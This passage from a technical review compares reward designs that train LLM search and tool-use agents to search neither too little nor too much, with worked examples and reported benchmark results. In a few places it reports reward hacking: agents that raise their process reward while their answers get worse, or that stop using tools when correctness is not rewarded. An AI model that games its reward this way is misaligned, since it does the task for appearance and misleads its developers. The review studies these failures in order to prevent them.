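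Their remedy is to compare first searches only with first searches, second with second, and so on. Agents trained this way made 2.72 calls per question instead of 2.36, and accuracy was 42.5% instead of 41.2%. A process reward can therefore make agents search too little even if it has no term for the number of searches and every individual score is fair.

How the labels define a good search also matters. When they covered only the quality of the query, a PPO agent averaged nearly four searches on every dataset, including those with single-fact questions, and scored 31.1%. Each search's score adds to the reward, so well-written but unnecessary searches increased it. With labels for necessity alone, the agent averaged 2.82 searches and scored 32.3%. With both kinds of label, it averaged 2.75 searches and scored 34.9%.

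Compared with an outcome reward, the full method raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points for both algorithms and both model sizes, without much change in the number of calls, so it improves searches rather than reducing them. The reward model scores only the searches an agent makes. If the agent guesses a fact it should have looked up, that step isn't scored as wrong, and the mistake can show up only in the final answer.

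### Listing the evidence an answer needs

A list of the evidence each question requires would reveal a missing search. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu et al., 2026) builds such lists, called necessary tool-evidence paths, for an agent that answers questions about images and can search by image or text. Each entry has a goal, the tool to use and the information to extract. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, writes the path from the agent's early attempts, removing unnecessary steps from the successful ones and adding missing steps to the failed ones.

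During training, another model judges whether each call pursues an unfinished goal and whether the agent's next piece of reasoning states the required information. For a path with $N$ entries, the process reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\left(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D\right)$$

where $H_{\text{info}}$ counts the pieces of information found and $H_{\text{goal}}$ the goals pursued. $M$ counts calls that match no unfinished goal, and $D$ counts repeated attempts at the same goal. Half of $R$ is added to the rewards for answer and format.

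For the perfume question, the path would have two entries, the singer and her birthplace. An agent that finds both with two searches gets an extra 0.5. A third search that matches neither goal lowers that bonus by 0.075, while stopping after the first search lowers it by 0.25, in addition to whatever the agent loses if its answer is wrong. Unlike a fixed penalty per search, this reward penalizes skipping a needed search more than making an unnecessary one.

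Long and colleagues also prove that useful retries still raise the expected reward. If the search for the birthplace returned nothing helpful, the agent has already received its 0.3 for pursuing that goal, so another attempt deducts 0.1 and adds 0.7 if it succeeds. With a chance of success $p$, the expected change is $(0.7p - 0.1)/N$, which is positive if $p$ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. The proof covers a single retry just before the answer and assumes accurate judgements. Counting the higher chance of a correct answer, which the proof leaves out, would lower the threshold.

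The penalty for repetition reduced redundant calls from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%, in a sample of 300 trajectories per agent. An agent rewarded only for pursuing goals, with no credit for information and no penalty for repetition, averaged 5.36 calls and 55.5% accuracy, compared with 1.55 calls and 69.7% for the full method. Late in training, the goal-only agent's process reward rose while its answers got worse, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

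An agent trained on an outcome reward reached 69.6% accuracy with 3.11 calls. The full method apparently halved the calls without lowering accuracy, but the two agents trained on different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These paths teach an agent much more about which searches to make than about when not to search. Of the 4,855 questions used to train the final model, only five needed no tool. An agent that correctly recalls the birthplace without searching also loses the 0.25, because the path requires a search for it.

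### When the judgement is wrong

Human checks suggest that the judges are usually right. Reviewers agreed with Wu and colleagues' judges on more than 95% of decisions, with DeepSeek-R1's labels for the reward model on 89%, and with Long and colleagues' judge in 97 of 100 cases.

GRPO can magnify the effect of the remaining errors. If a group has five correct trajectories with two good steps each, and HiPRAG's judge wrongly fails one step, four trajectories earn 1.4 and one earns 1.2. That one gets an advantage of −2, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. Random errors should largely cancel out over many groups, but systematic ones would not.

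When Wu and colleagues replaced their judges with 4-billion-parameter models, the under-search rate rose from 38.1% to 42.4% and accuracy fell from 64.1% to 63.4%, while the over-search rate stayed at 4.9%. A weak verifier accepts some false statements, which rewards the agent for not having checked them. With 30-billion-parameter judges, accuracy was 64.0%, so developers don't need the most expensive models.

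The extra computation is modest too. HiPRAG's tests take up 13% of each training step's time, and the tool-call reward model makes each step 8.8% longer. Neither is needed once the agent is trained. Yan and colleagues' labels require about 52,000 attempts, all before training. For the evidence paths, a strong model must write one for every question.

Labels and paths fixed in advance can also go out of date as the model trains. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), which deals with agents that look up facts before generating images, defines the knowledge boundary as specific to a model and notes that it moves during training. Huang and colleagues' results give an idea of how far. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 4.3% to 14.1% on the hard questions from Natural Questions and from 41.4% to 62.5% on the easy ones. Some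 of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

As a model learns new facts, some of its tool-required labels become out of date and train it to search for what it now knows. This wastes searches but does little harm to accuracy. HiPRAG avoids stale labels by testing the current model at every step, and Tang and colleagues do so by reclassifying questions during training. A tool-free label that was wrong from the start, because the model had guessed the answer by luck, is more dangerous than a stale one.

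Fresh tests can still be noisy. If the model can answer one of its own queries correctly 30% of the time without searching, HiPRAG's over-search test will flag a useful search as unnecessary about 30% of the time, and the agent will lose part of its bonus.

Confident mistakes are harder to catch because HiPRAG's verifier has no search engine and is prompted to rely on the step itself and "your own general knowledge". This makes it least dependable on obscure facts, which an agent most needs to look up. If the agent and the verifier make the same factual error, the step passes. During training, comparing the final answer with the reference answer usually exposes the error, and a wrong answer earns no bonus. In use, there is no verifier or reference answer, and an agent that is confident about a false birthplace is unlikely to search for the correct one.

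## Controlling the strength and timing of the penalty

A developer who knows which searches to penalise still has to decide how strongly to penalise them. The penalty's effect is hard to control under GRPO, because the algorithm magnifies even a tiny penalty when every attempt in a group is correct. Several methods published in 2026 still reward the agent for using fewer tools but limit how much this reward can affect an update.

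### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO usually adds all the rewards for an attempt together and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} + w\,\frac{e_i - \operatorname{mean}(e)}{\operatorname{std}(e)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for correctness, $e_i$ is the reward for efficiency and $w$ is its weight. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions without changing their order. Apart from that step, Hashemi and colleagues' formula has the same structure.

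Separate normalisation helps when every attempt is correct. In the earlier group of four correct attempts, the one that answered from memory had an advantage of 1.73 regardless of the size of the penalty. With separate normalisation and a weight of 0.2, its advantage is 0.35 before the final rescaling, so the weight controls the strength of the penalty as the developer intended.

GDPO helps less when accuracy and efficiency conflict. Suppose two attempts search and answer correctly, a third guesses without searching and is wrong, and skipping the search earns the same reward as a correct answer. Each attempt then has a total reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. GDPO's advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for accuracy and the opposite for efficiency, so with equal weights they also add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues use this pattern of rewards as an example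 where GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

The conflict can also reverse the ranking of two attempts. In the group of five used earlier, four correct attempts made one, two, two and four searches, and a wrong one made none. With equal weights, the correct attempt with four searches gets −1.16, while the wrong one gets −0.64. This happens because normalisation puts differences in search counts on the same scale as differences in correctness. The correct attempt ranks higher only if $w$ is below about 0.83.

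Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool-call formatting, mathematics and code, but not on search agents. In mathematics, they rewarded answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Models learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and their accuracy dropped at first. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the reward only for correct answers worked better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with GDPO scored 57.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% when wrong answers could also receive the length reward.

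In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) tried GDPO with a reward for making fewer tool calls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on When2Tool, a set of 18 tool-use environments. The table gives accuracy, with calls per question in brackets.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
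| None | 88.1% (1.33) | 88.9% (1.41) | 75.7% (1.47) |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 93.9% (0.13) | 87.0% (0.16) | 82.2% (0.69) |
| GDPO | 93.9% (0.08) | 89.8% (0.14) | 76.9% (0.52) |
| PAPO | 95.7% (0.12) | 89.2% (0.15) | 84.9% (0.71) |

On hard tasks, GDPO made a quarter fewer tool calls than GRPO, and its accuracy was 5.3 points lower. This looks like the tool-use equivalent of under-search, but that is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy and call counts. They class GDPO as a gating method, so their version may have withheld the efficiency reward from wrong answers, although their definition of the reward doesn't include that condition.

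PAPO, their own method, adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When the signs differ, it shrinks the accuracy advantage towards zero but never past it, so a correct attempt with an above-average accuracy score always ranks above a wrong one. The wrong guess in the group of five still benefits from having made no searches, because its negative accuracy advantage shrinks towards zero.

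### Comparing efficiency only among correct attempts

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) leave wrong attempts out of the efficiency comparison. Their method, hierarchical decoupled policy optimisation (HDPO), calculates an accuracy advantage over all attempts in a group and an efficiency advantage over the correct attempts alone. A correct attempt with $T$ tool calls gets an efficiency reward of $1/(T+1)$. Wrong attempts get an efficiency advantage of zero, as do all attempts if fewer than two are correct. In training, accuracy has a weight of 1 and efficiency a weight of 0.15.

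This rule also affects when the penalty matters. Early in training, few groups contain two correct attempts, so accuracy dominates the training signal. The incentive to make fewer calls grows as the agent improves. SAAS achieves a similar order by adding its penalty later, but HDPO doesn't require choosing when to switch.

The next table shows the advantages in the group of five. GRPO uses an additive penalty of 0.1 per search, GDPO and PAPO use equal weights, and HDPO uses its published weight. The GDPO and PAPO values leave out the final rescaling.

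| Attempt | GRPO | GDPO | PAPO | HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 search | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Correct, 2 searches | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Correct, 4 searches | −0.06 | −1.16 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, no search | −1.91 | −0.64 | −0.82 | −2.00 |

Under HDPO, a wrong guess gets no credit for skipping the search. A lucky guess still does, but the weight keeps that credit small. Suppose that in each group of four attempts, one answers from memory and the other three search and are always right. GRPO with a summed reward then favours answering from memory once those answers are right more than half the time. The threshold rises to 87% under HDPO and 80% under GDPO with a weight of 0.2, but under GDPO with equal weights, any chance of a correct guess is enough. These thresholds follow from the formulas and are not published results.

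Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images and can run code or search. In one case they report, the rate of tool use was 2%, compared with 98% under standard GRPO. On reasoning questions about charts, the hardest benchmark in their comparison of weights, accuracy was 51.0% with no efficiency term, 54.1% when the term had a weight of 0.15, and 51.5% at 0.20. Scores on the other four benchmarks were also lower at 0.20 than at 0.15. Yan and colleagues think the larger weight discouraged tool use on hard tasks, but they give no call counts for the different weights, so under-use of tools is again inferred. About a third of the training questions involved search, but the published benchmarks cover visual perception, documents and mathematics.

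### Ranking attempts by Pareto dominance

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian et al., 2026) replaces most of the weighted sum with a ranking. One attempt dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and efficiency, and better on one of them. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives rank 2, and so on. The rank largely determines an attempt's advantage. A weighted sum of accuracy and efficiency then adjusts the advantage within each rank, but never enough to lift an attempt above one with a better rank.

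The efficiency reward is $e^{-\alpha|m-n|}$, where $m$ is the number of calls, $n is the fewest calls in any successful attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the severity of the penalty. As in OTC-GRPO, $n$ can fall during training, so a correct guess made without any calls can lower it to zero.

In the group of five, $n$ is 1. The correct attempt with one search has rank 1, and those with two searches have rank 2. The correct attempt with four searches shares rank 3 with the wrong guess, because it is more accurate but further from the minimum. Pareto dominance treats accuracy and efficiency as equally important, so only the weights can separate these two attempts. With Li and colleagues' preferred weights, 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for efficiency, the correct attempt scores higher. With 0.2 and 0.8, the wrong guess can score higher, depending on $\alpha$.

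Training starts with a weighted sum of the rewards. This sum counts for more when the agent finds better combinations of accuracy and efficiency. In a second stage, the ranking replaces the sum.

On HotpotQA, the harder of the two search benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 45.2% with 0.9 searches per question, 8.6 points above OTC and 11.1 above Search-R1. The baseline scores match those in OTC's paper, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. Other differences in training may therefore account for part of the gain. Their tests on Natural Questions with a 3-billion-parameter model also suggest this, because the agent scored 46.9% without Pareto ranking and 48.0% with it, both well above OTC's 44.4%.

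In the same tests, giving efficiency too much weight (weights of 0.2 and 0.8) reduced accuracy on Natural Questions to 41.3% and searches from 0.9 to 0.6 per question. The drop suggests under-search, which Li and colleagues did not measure. They also did not check whether an average of 0.9 searches was enough for HotpotQA's multi-hop questions.

### Scaling the penalty to the length of the task

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, work with agents that may make dozens of tool calls on one question. Their reward multiplies three factors: correctness, which is 1 or 0, a factor for tool calls and a factor for tokens. The tool factor is

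$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{(m-n)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group. The token factor has the same form.

Because the excess is relative to $n$, an extra call is penalized less on tasks that need more calls. If the correct attempt with the fewest calls used two, a third call lowers the tool factor to 0.76. If it used 20, a 21st call lowers the factor only to about 0.98.

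The formula fails if any correct attempt used no tools. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to $n$ to avoid dividing by zero, but the tool factor for every attempt that did search is then practically zero. If one attempt in a group of five guesses correctly, three search and are right, and one is wrong, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of 2 and each of the others −0.5. The three successful searches therefore get the same negative advantage as the wrong answer. Correct guesses should be rare on long research tasks, but this problem makes the formula a poor choice for simple factual questions. The minimum applies only to one group, so a lucky guess does not affect later updates, unlike in OTC-GRPO.

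Xie and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without parts of this reward. The table gives accuracy, with tool-call rounds per question in brackets.

| Benchmark | Without the efficiency comparison | Full reward | Without the correctness factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | 78.0% (15.54) | 77.0% (10.87) | 44.0% (1.42) |
| GAIA | 64.1% (25.42) | 69.9% (20.13) | 13.6% (0.07) |
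| BrowseComp | 33.9% (74.10) | 32.8% (47.22) | 0.7% (0.20) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.3% (31.05) | 27.8% (19.51) | 12.4% (1.17) |

On BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, the two hardest benchmarks, the full reward cut tool calls by more than a third and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. These small losses could be due to too little searching or to chance, and Xie and colleagues did not check whether any of the eliminated calls were necessary. When the correctness factor was removed, the agent almost stopped using tools, a clear case of reward hacking.

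They also trained an agent starting from Tongyi DeepResearch, an existing search agent. Its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 41.0% to 44.7%, while its calls fell from 63.7 to 47.6. That training included an extra stage of imitating short, successful attempts, so these changes cannot be attributed entirely to the reward.

### Penalising tool use only on easier questions

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) applies the penalty only when a question seems easy for the current model. It penalises the tool calls of correct attempts if fewer than 80% of the attempts in the group fail. This is a generous definition of easy. In groups of 16, four correct answers are enough, so the penalty can push a model to use fewer tools on a question that it gets wrong three times out of four.

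Another safeguard limits the size of the efficiency advantage. Fang and Sun normalise accuracy and efficiency separately, then clip the efficiency part to 99% of the size of the accuracy part, plus a small constant. They multiply the result by 0.9 before adding it to the accuracy part. In the group of five, ignoring the constant, the correct attempt with four searches keeps a positive advantage of 0.05, and the wrong guess stays at −2. When all attempts are correct, the accuracy part is zero, so the limit shrinks to the small constant and GRPO cannot turn a mild penalty into a severe one.

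The main tests used a code interpreter on mathematics problems. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27.3% with 1.57 calls per problem, compared with 27.1% and 2.01 calls under ordinary GRPO. On easy school problems, calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%.

In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, clipping the penalty raised the number of calls per problem on the 2025 AIME from 0.27 to 0.70. The score rose from 20.0% to 26.7%, the same as under ordinary GRPO. Fang and Sun conclude that the unclipped penalty suppressed useful calls, but they infer this from the scores, which differ by two problems out of 30.

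When they disabled tools, their model outscored the GRPO model by 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME, which suggests that it had learned to do more of the reasoning itself. A search agent cannot replace a missing fact with reasoning. In a small test on Search-R1's question-answering datasets, searches fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, and average accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. The baseline searched just once per question even on multi-hop datasets, so there were few searches to cut, and the test is weak evidence on whether the penalty is safe for agents that search more.

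### Fixed budgets and a choice of effort

All these methods judge an attempt partly by what the model does during training, but CARE-PO gives each question a fixed budget of tool calls before training starts. To set the budget, Ye and colleagues start with a successful example solution. A language model reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence those steps must find. The number of steps becomes the budget, and a second prompt checks whether that budget is achievable.

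For a question with budget $B$, an attempt with $S$ calls has the cost

$$u = \frac{S + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - C)$$

where $C$ is the share of the listed evidence that the attempt found. An exact repeat therefore counts twice, and missing evidence counts as extra spending. The reward is

$$R = V \cdot \bigl[1 + 0.5\tanh\bigl(\gamma(1-u)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The delivered value $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and $bC$ for a wrong one, so a failed attempt earns partial credit for its evidence. The second factor rewards efficiency and stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The user sets the effort with a "low" or "high" tag in the prompt. Low effort sets $\gamma$ to 1.5 and makes each call matter more, while high effort sets $\gamma$ to 0.67 and raises $b$ to 0.30. Each training attempt gets a random tag, or sometimes none, so a single model learns both settings.

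The table gives the reward for a correct answer when the agent found all the evidence without repeating a call. It uses budgets of 3 and 10 to show how the reward scales, although the training questions had budgets between 3 and 5.

| Tool calls | Budget 3, low effort | Budget 3, high effort | Budget 10, low effort | Budget 10, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
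| 4 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

At low effort, the first call over the budget lowers the reward by 0.23 if the budget is 3, but by only 0.07 if it is 10. A slightly wrong budget changes the strength of the penalty, but making fewer calls still gives a higher reward if the answer and the evidence are the same.

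Every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, because a correct answer earns at least 0.50 and a wrong one at most 0.45, even with all the evidence and very few calls. Among failed attempts, one that never searched earns 0, while one that used two of its three budgeted calls and found half the evidence earns 0.14 at high effort. When a whole group fails, GRPO therefore reinforces the attempts that made progress, whereas with an additive search penalty it would reinforce those that gave up.

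A lucky guess without any calls finds none of the evidence, so it has a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 1. An agent that uses the full budget, finds all the evidence and answers correctly earns the same reward, so searching within the budget raises the expected reward whenever it makes a correct answer more likely. The drawback is that an agent that already knows the answer gains little from skipping the search. With a budget of 3, it would earn 1.23 at low effort by finding all the evidence in two calls.

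Ye and colleagues add the example solution to every group to keep training from producing an agent that never calls a tool. When the model's own attempts fail, the solution raises the group's average, so failed attempts without calls fall below it. The next table gives success rates on GAIA, with calls per question in brackets. OTC's 27-billion-parameter result was measured before its collapse.

| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
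|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

Higher effort always led to more calls, but it improved the success rate only for the 9-billion-parameter model. The low-effort tag was not enough without training, as that model still made 7.01 calls and scored 37.0%. More than half of that model's reduction in calls at low effort came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call limit, almost all of which had failed.

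Results on multi-hop questions depended on the model. On MuSiQue, the hardest of these benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter agent at low effort scored 19.8% with 2.74 calls. It scored 4.2 points above OTC and only 1.6 points below the untrained model, which made more than twice as many calls. The 9-billion-parameter agent lost accuracy on all four multi-hop benchmarks at both settings. Its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort. On Bamboogle, it averaged only 0.50 calls at low effort, so it used no tool on at least half of the questions. It got about 43% right, compared with 61% at high effort, where it averaged 1.20 calls.

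Ye and colleagues also measured part of the under-search directly by having a language model label every call that the 9-billion-parameter model made on GAIA before and after training. At low effort, 58% of the reduction in calls came from repeats, 20% from calls that added no information, and 21% from calls labelled necessary. The trained model made about one fewer necessary call per question, a drop of roughly a third. Its success rate hardly changed, perhaps because it avoided so many fruitless loops or found shorter routes that made some of those calls unnecessary. They did not label the calls on the multi-hop benchmarks, where the model's low call counts and lost accuracy suggest that under-search did more harm.

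## Rewarding enough search, or leaving out the penalty

Instead of limiting a penalty, some developers reward an agent for searching enough. Others leave search out of the reward and choose training questions so that the agent learns when searching helps.

### A reward for the first search

An agent that never searches cannot find out that searching improves its answers. Song and colleagues dealt with this in R1-Searcher (2025), the predecessor of R1-Searcher++, by splitting training into two stages. In the first, the answer doesn't count, and an attempt with $n$ searches earns

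$$R = 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[n \ge 1] + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{format correct}]$$

This stage used 350 questions. The second stage used 8,148 and dropped the search reward, leaving only the answer's F1 score, minus 2 for a format error.

When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model did not use the search engine at all, although nothing in the reward penalised searching. With both stages, the same model got 74.6% of HotpotQA questions right, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 39.8% when it retrieved once without this training. That gain reflects the combined effect of both stages.

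The 0.5 reward gets an agent to start searching, but it is the same for one search as for five. One of Song and colleagues' examples asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. An agent trained to imitate example solutions misremembered the king as George III and searched only for the date of his death. That one search would have earned the full 0.5. The agent trained by reinforcement learning looked up the king first, found William IV, and then searched for the date. It probably learned from the second stage's answer reward to make both searches.

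### A target range for long investigations

Research tasks can take dozens of searches, so a reward for the first one gives little guidance. In *SearchArt* (2026), Huawei's cloud post-training team trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}}$$

The last term depends on $x$, the number of turns divided by the maximum of 100:

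$$R_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1 + (x/0.1)^2 & x < 0.1 \\ (x-0.1)/0.1 & 0.1 \le x < 0.2 \\ 1 & 0.2 \le x \le 0.7 \\ 1 - (x-0.7)/0.1 & 0.7 < x \le 0.8 \\ -\bigl((x-0.8)/0.2\bigr)^2 & x > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

| Turns | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 to 70 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{turn}}$ | −0.96 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

The curve applies to both correct and wrong answers. If the format is the same, a correct answer still earns more than a wrong one as long as $\lambda_2$ is below 0.5. When every attempt in a group is wrong, such a term could train the agent to fill up turns, but SearchArt avoids this by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose attempts are all wrong or all right.

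The thresholds are the same for every task, which is a weakness. In the team's synthetic dataset, 21% of the search trajectories took at least 80 turns, where the turn reward is zero or negative.

The team tested both the original and the trained model on two benchmarks. The score rose from 58.4 to 63.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 44.7 to 52.6 on DeepResearch Bench. On BrowseComp, the trained model scored 70.1, compared with the original model's officially reported score of 61.0.

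The median BrowseComp attempt took 20 turns both before and after training, but the 90th percentile rose from 81 to 99. The turn reward is negative beyond 80 turns, so something else probably caused this increase. Before reinforcement learning, the model had imitated successful trajectories of up to 100 turns. SearchArt also gives the agent a tool that scores the evidence for an answer from 0 to 100, and the agent may give a definite answer only if the score exceeds 90. The experiments include no run without the turn reward, so its contribution is unknown.

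### Paying for search only when the answer earns credit

A bonus for every search can cause too much searching, the opposite of the problem with an additive penalty. When every attempt in a group is wrong, GRPO favours the one with the most searches, however small the bonus. The agent can raise its reward on questions it cannot answer by sending more queries, even irrelevant ones. *VideoSearcher* (2026) also warns that rewarding every tool call can lead to over-search. In ProMMSearchAgent's run with a bonus for any search, the agent ended up searching on nearly every question.

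Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested IGPO, a reward that scores each search by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent trained with IGPO averaged 2.99 searches per question, compared with 1.72 for one trained on an outcome reward, and was no more accurate (49.1% against 49.5%). Zhao and colleagues think the agent over-searched because the per-search scores dominate the update when the final answer is wrong.

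But rewarding useful searches does not guarantee that an agent will make more of them. With a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the IGPO agent searched exactly once per question and scored 29.7%, compared with 45.5% for the agent trained with the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the weaker model's probabilities.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, make the bonus depend on the answer. Their agent uses a search engine that is sensitive to wording, so it may have to try several names for the same thing before it finds the evidence. A judge grades the answer $y$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The two main parts of the reward are

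$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9\,y, \qquad R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tool calls. Nong and colleagues add the two parts, subtract penalties for format errors and repetition, and clip the total to a fixed range. Before clipping and penalties, a fully correct answer earns 0.90 with no calls, 0.945 with 10, and 1.035 with 30 or more. A wrong answer earns no bonus, and extra calls can never make up for a lower grade.

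This removes the incentive to pad failed attempts, but it leaves one to pad successful ones. If four attempts at the perfume question are all correct and make two, two, three and four searches, normalising their rewards within the group gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. The update then reinforces unnecessary searches, just as a penalty can reinforce a lucky guess. The bonus can also outweigh a loss of accuracy. An agent that is right 60% of the time without any calls would earn the same average reward with 30 calls if its accuracy fell to about 52%.

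Nong and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with this reward. They also raised the context length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and added a context window that keeps all of the agent's reasoning but only the five most recent tool results. The table shows accuracy with and without these changes. All three trained versions had the search bonus.

| Version | xbench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
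|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| Full method | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Without the context window | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| With a 64,000-token context | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

Without the context window, the trained agent scored below the untrained model on all three benchmarks, so the bonus alone was not enough to produce the gains. The full agent averaged 54.9 calls, compared with 29.5 without the window. Both had the same bonus, which stopped growing at 30 calls, so better handling of old search results probably accounts for most of the difference.

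With the shorter context, tool use fell sharply during training, and only 67% of test attempts ended in a valid answer. An attempt that runs out of context before answering earns no credit and therefore no bonus. These results support the conjecture that an outcome reward can discourage searching when long searches keep an agent from finishing, as may have happened in *MultiAgent-OPD*.

*DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026) encourages more tool calls when the answer is wrong by setting a higher target number of calls for failed attempts than for successful ones. It assumes that the agent failed for lack of evidence. This should help an agent that gives up too early, but *SearchAuditor* found that agents more often fail because they mishandle evidence they already have, which more calls would not necessarily fix.

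Another option is to reward the agent for finding evidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026, not the similarly titled 2025 paper) compares such a reward with an outcome reward on 1,200 questions with annotated evidence. With the evidence reward, the agent found none of the evidence for 551 questions, down from 616, and all of it for 167, up from 142. Unlike a bonus per call, this reward gives no credit for irrelevant searches, but it requires a list of the evidence for each question.

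### Rewarding only correctness

Cui and colleagues argue that extra rewards for tool calls distort the task, and they train on correctness alone. Their agent answers questions about images with tools that read text, parse charts and locate objects. At a point $s$ in its reasoning, the expected gain from calling a tool is

$$\Delta_{\text{call}}(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{no call})$$

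The reward favours a call only if it makes a correct answer more likely. The model can learn this only from questions where the call changes the outcome, so Cui and colleagues look for those questions first. They stop the model before its first tool call and let it finish four times with the tool's output and four times without it. They class a question as repairable if the output raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as harmful if the output lowers the rate by at least that much. They class questions as reasoning if success varies for other reasons, and as hard if the model nearly always fails. They leave out questions that the model consistently solves.

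Training starts with a mix of 50% repairable, 25% harmful, 10% reasoning and 15% hard questions. Every 100 steps, Cui and colleagues remeasure the effect of tool calls and give more weight to the classes where calls help, do harm, or would have helped if the agent had made them. This adds about 3.6% to the computation for generating attempts.

The method averaged 82.6% accuracy on six visual perception benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for ordinary GRPO on the same data, and 46.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.8%. Keeping the starting mix fixed gave 80.6% and 44.5%, so both the selection of questions and the later adjustments appear to have helped.

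Ordinary GRPO also had no penalty, yet its rate of tool use fell from 57.6% to 31.0%, compared with 45.2% under the full method. Its accuracy on training questions peaked at 66% around step 400 and then fell to 52%. Attempts with and without tools both got worse, so the drop in tool use cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy. But the drop does show that leaving out the penalty doesn't always keep an agent using its tools.

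The starting mix of questions had a very large effect on tool use:

| Change to the starting mix | Tool use | Perception accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 82.6% |
| No repairable questions | 1.2% | 76.6% |
| Repairable questions given four times the weight | 98.1% | 81.2% |
| No harmful questions | 83.4% | 80.2% |

The training data can therefore cause either fault, even when the reward ignores tool use. Song and colleagues found a similar effect with text search. When they replaced the hardest questions in R1-Searcher's training set with easier ones, the agent searched less and its average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.8%.

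*SearchMaster* (2026) applies this idea to question writing. One model writes the questions and another searches for the answers. The writer's reward increases, up to a cap, with the number of searches in the successful attempt that used the fewest. A lucky guess therefore lowers the writer's reward for that question, whereas under OTC-GRPO it would lower the search agent's reward for attempts that looked the answer up.

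Cui and colleagues' method would need changes for text search. One chart reading can settle a question about an image, but the first of two necessary searches may not improve the answer alone. A developer would have to let the agent finish its searches before measuring the gain. Unnecessary searches that do no harm also have a gain of zero, so this reward doesn't discourage them.

If correctness is the only reward, how it is measured matters more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compares three rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model, with three runs each. The exact-match reward did worst in every comparison, even when the test also used exact match. Rewards that gave partial credit through the F1 score did better, possibly because fewer groups ended up with the same score for every attempt.

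### When the search engine lacks the answer

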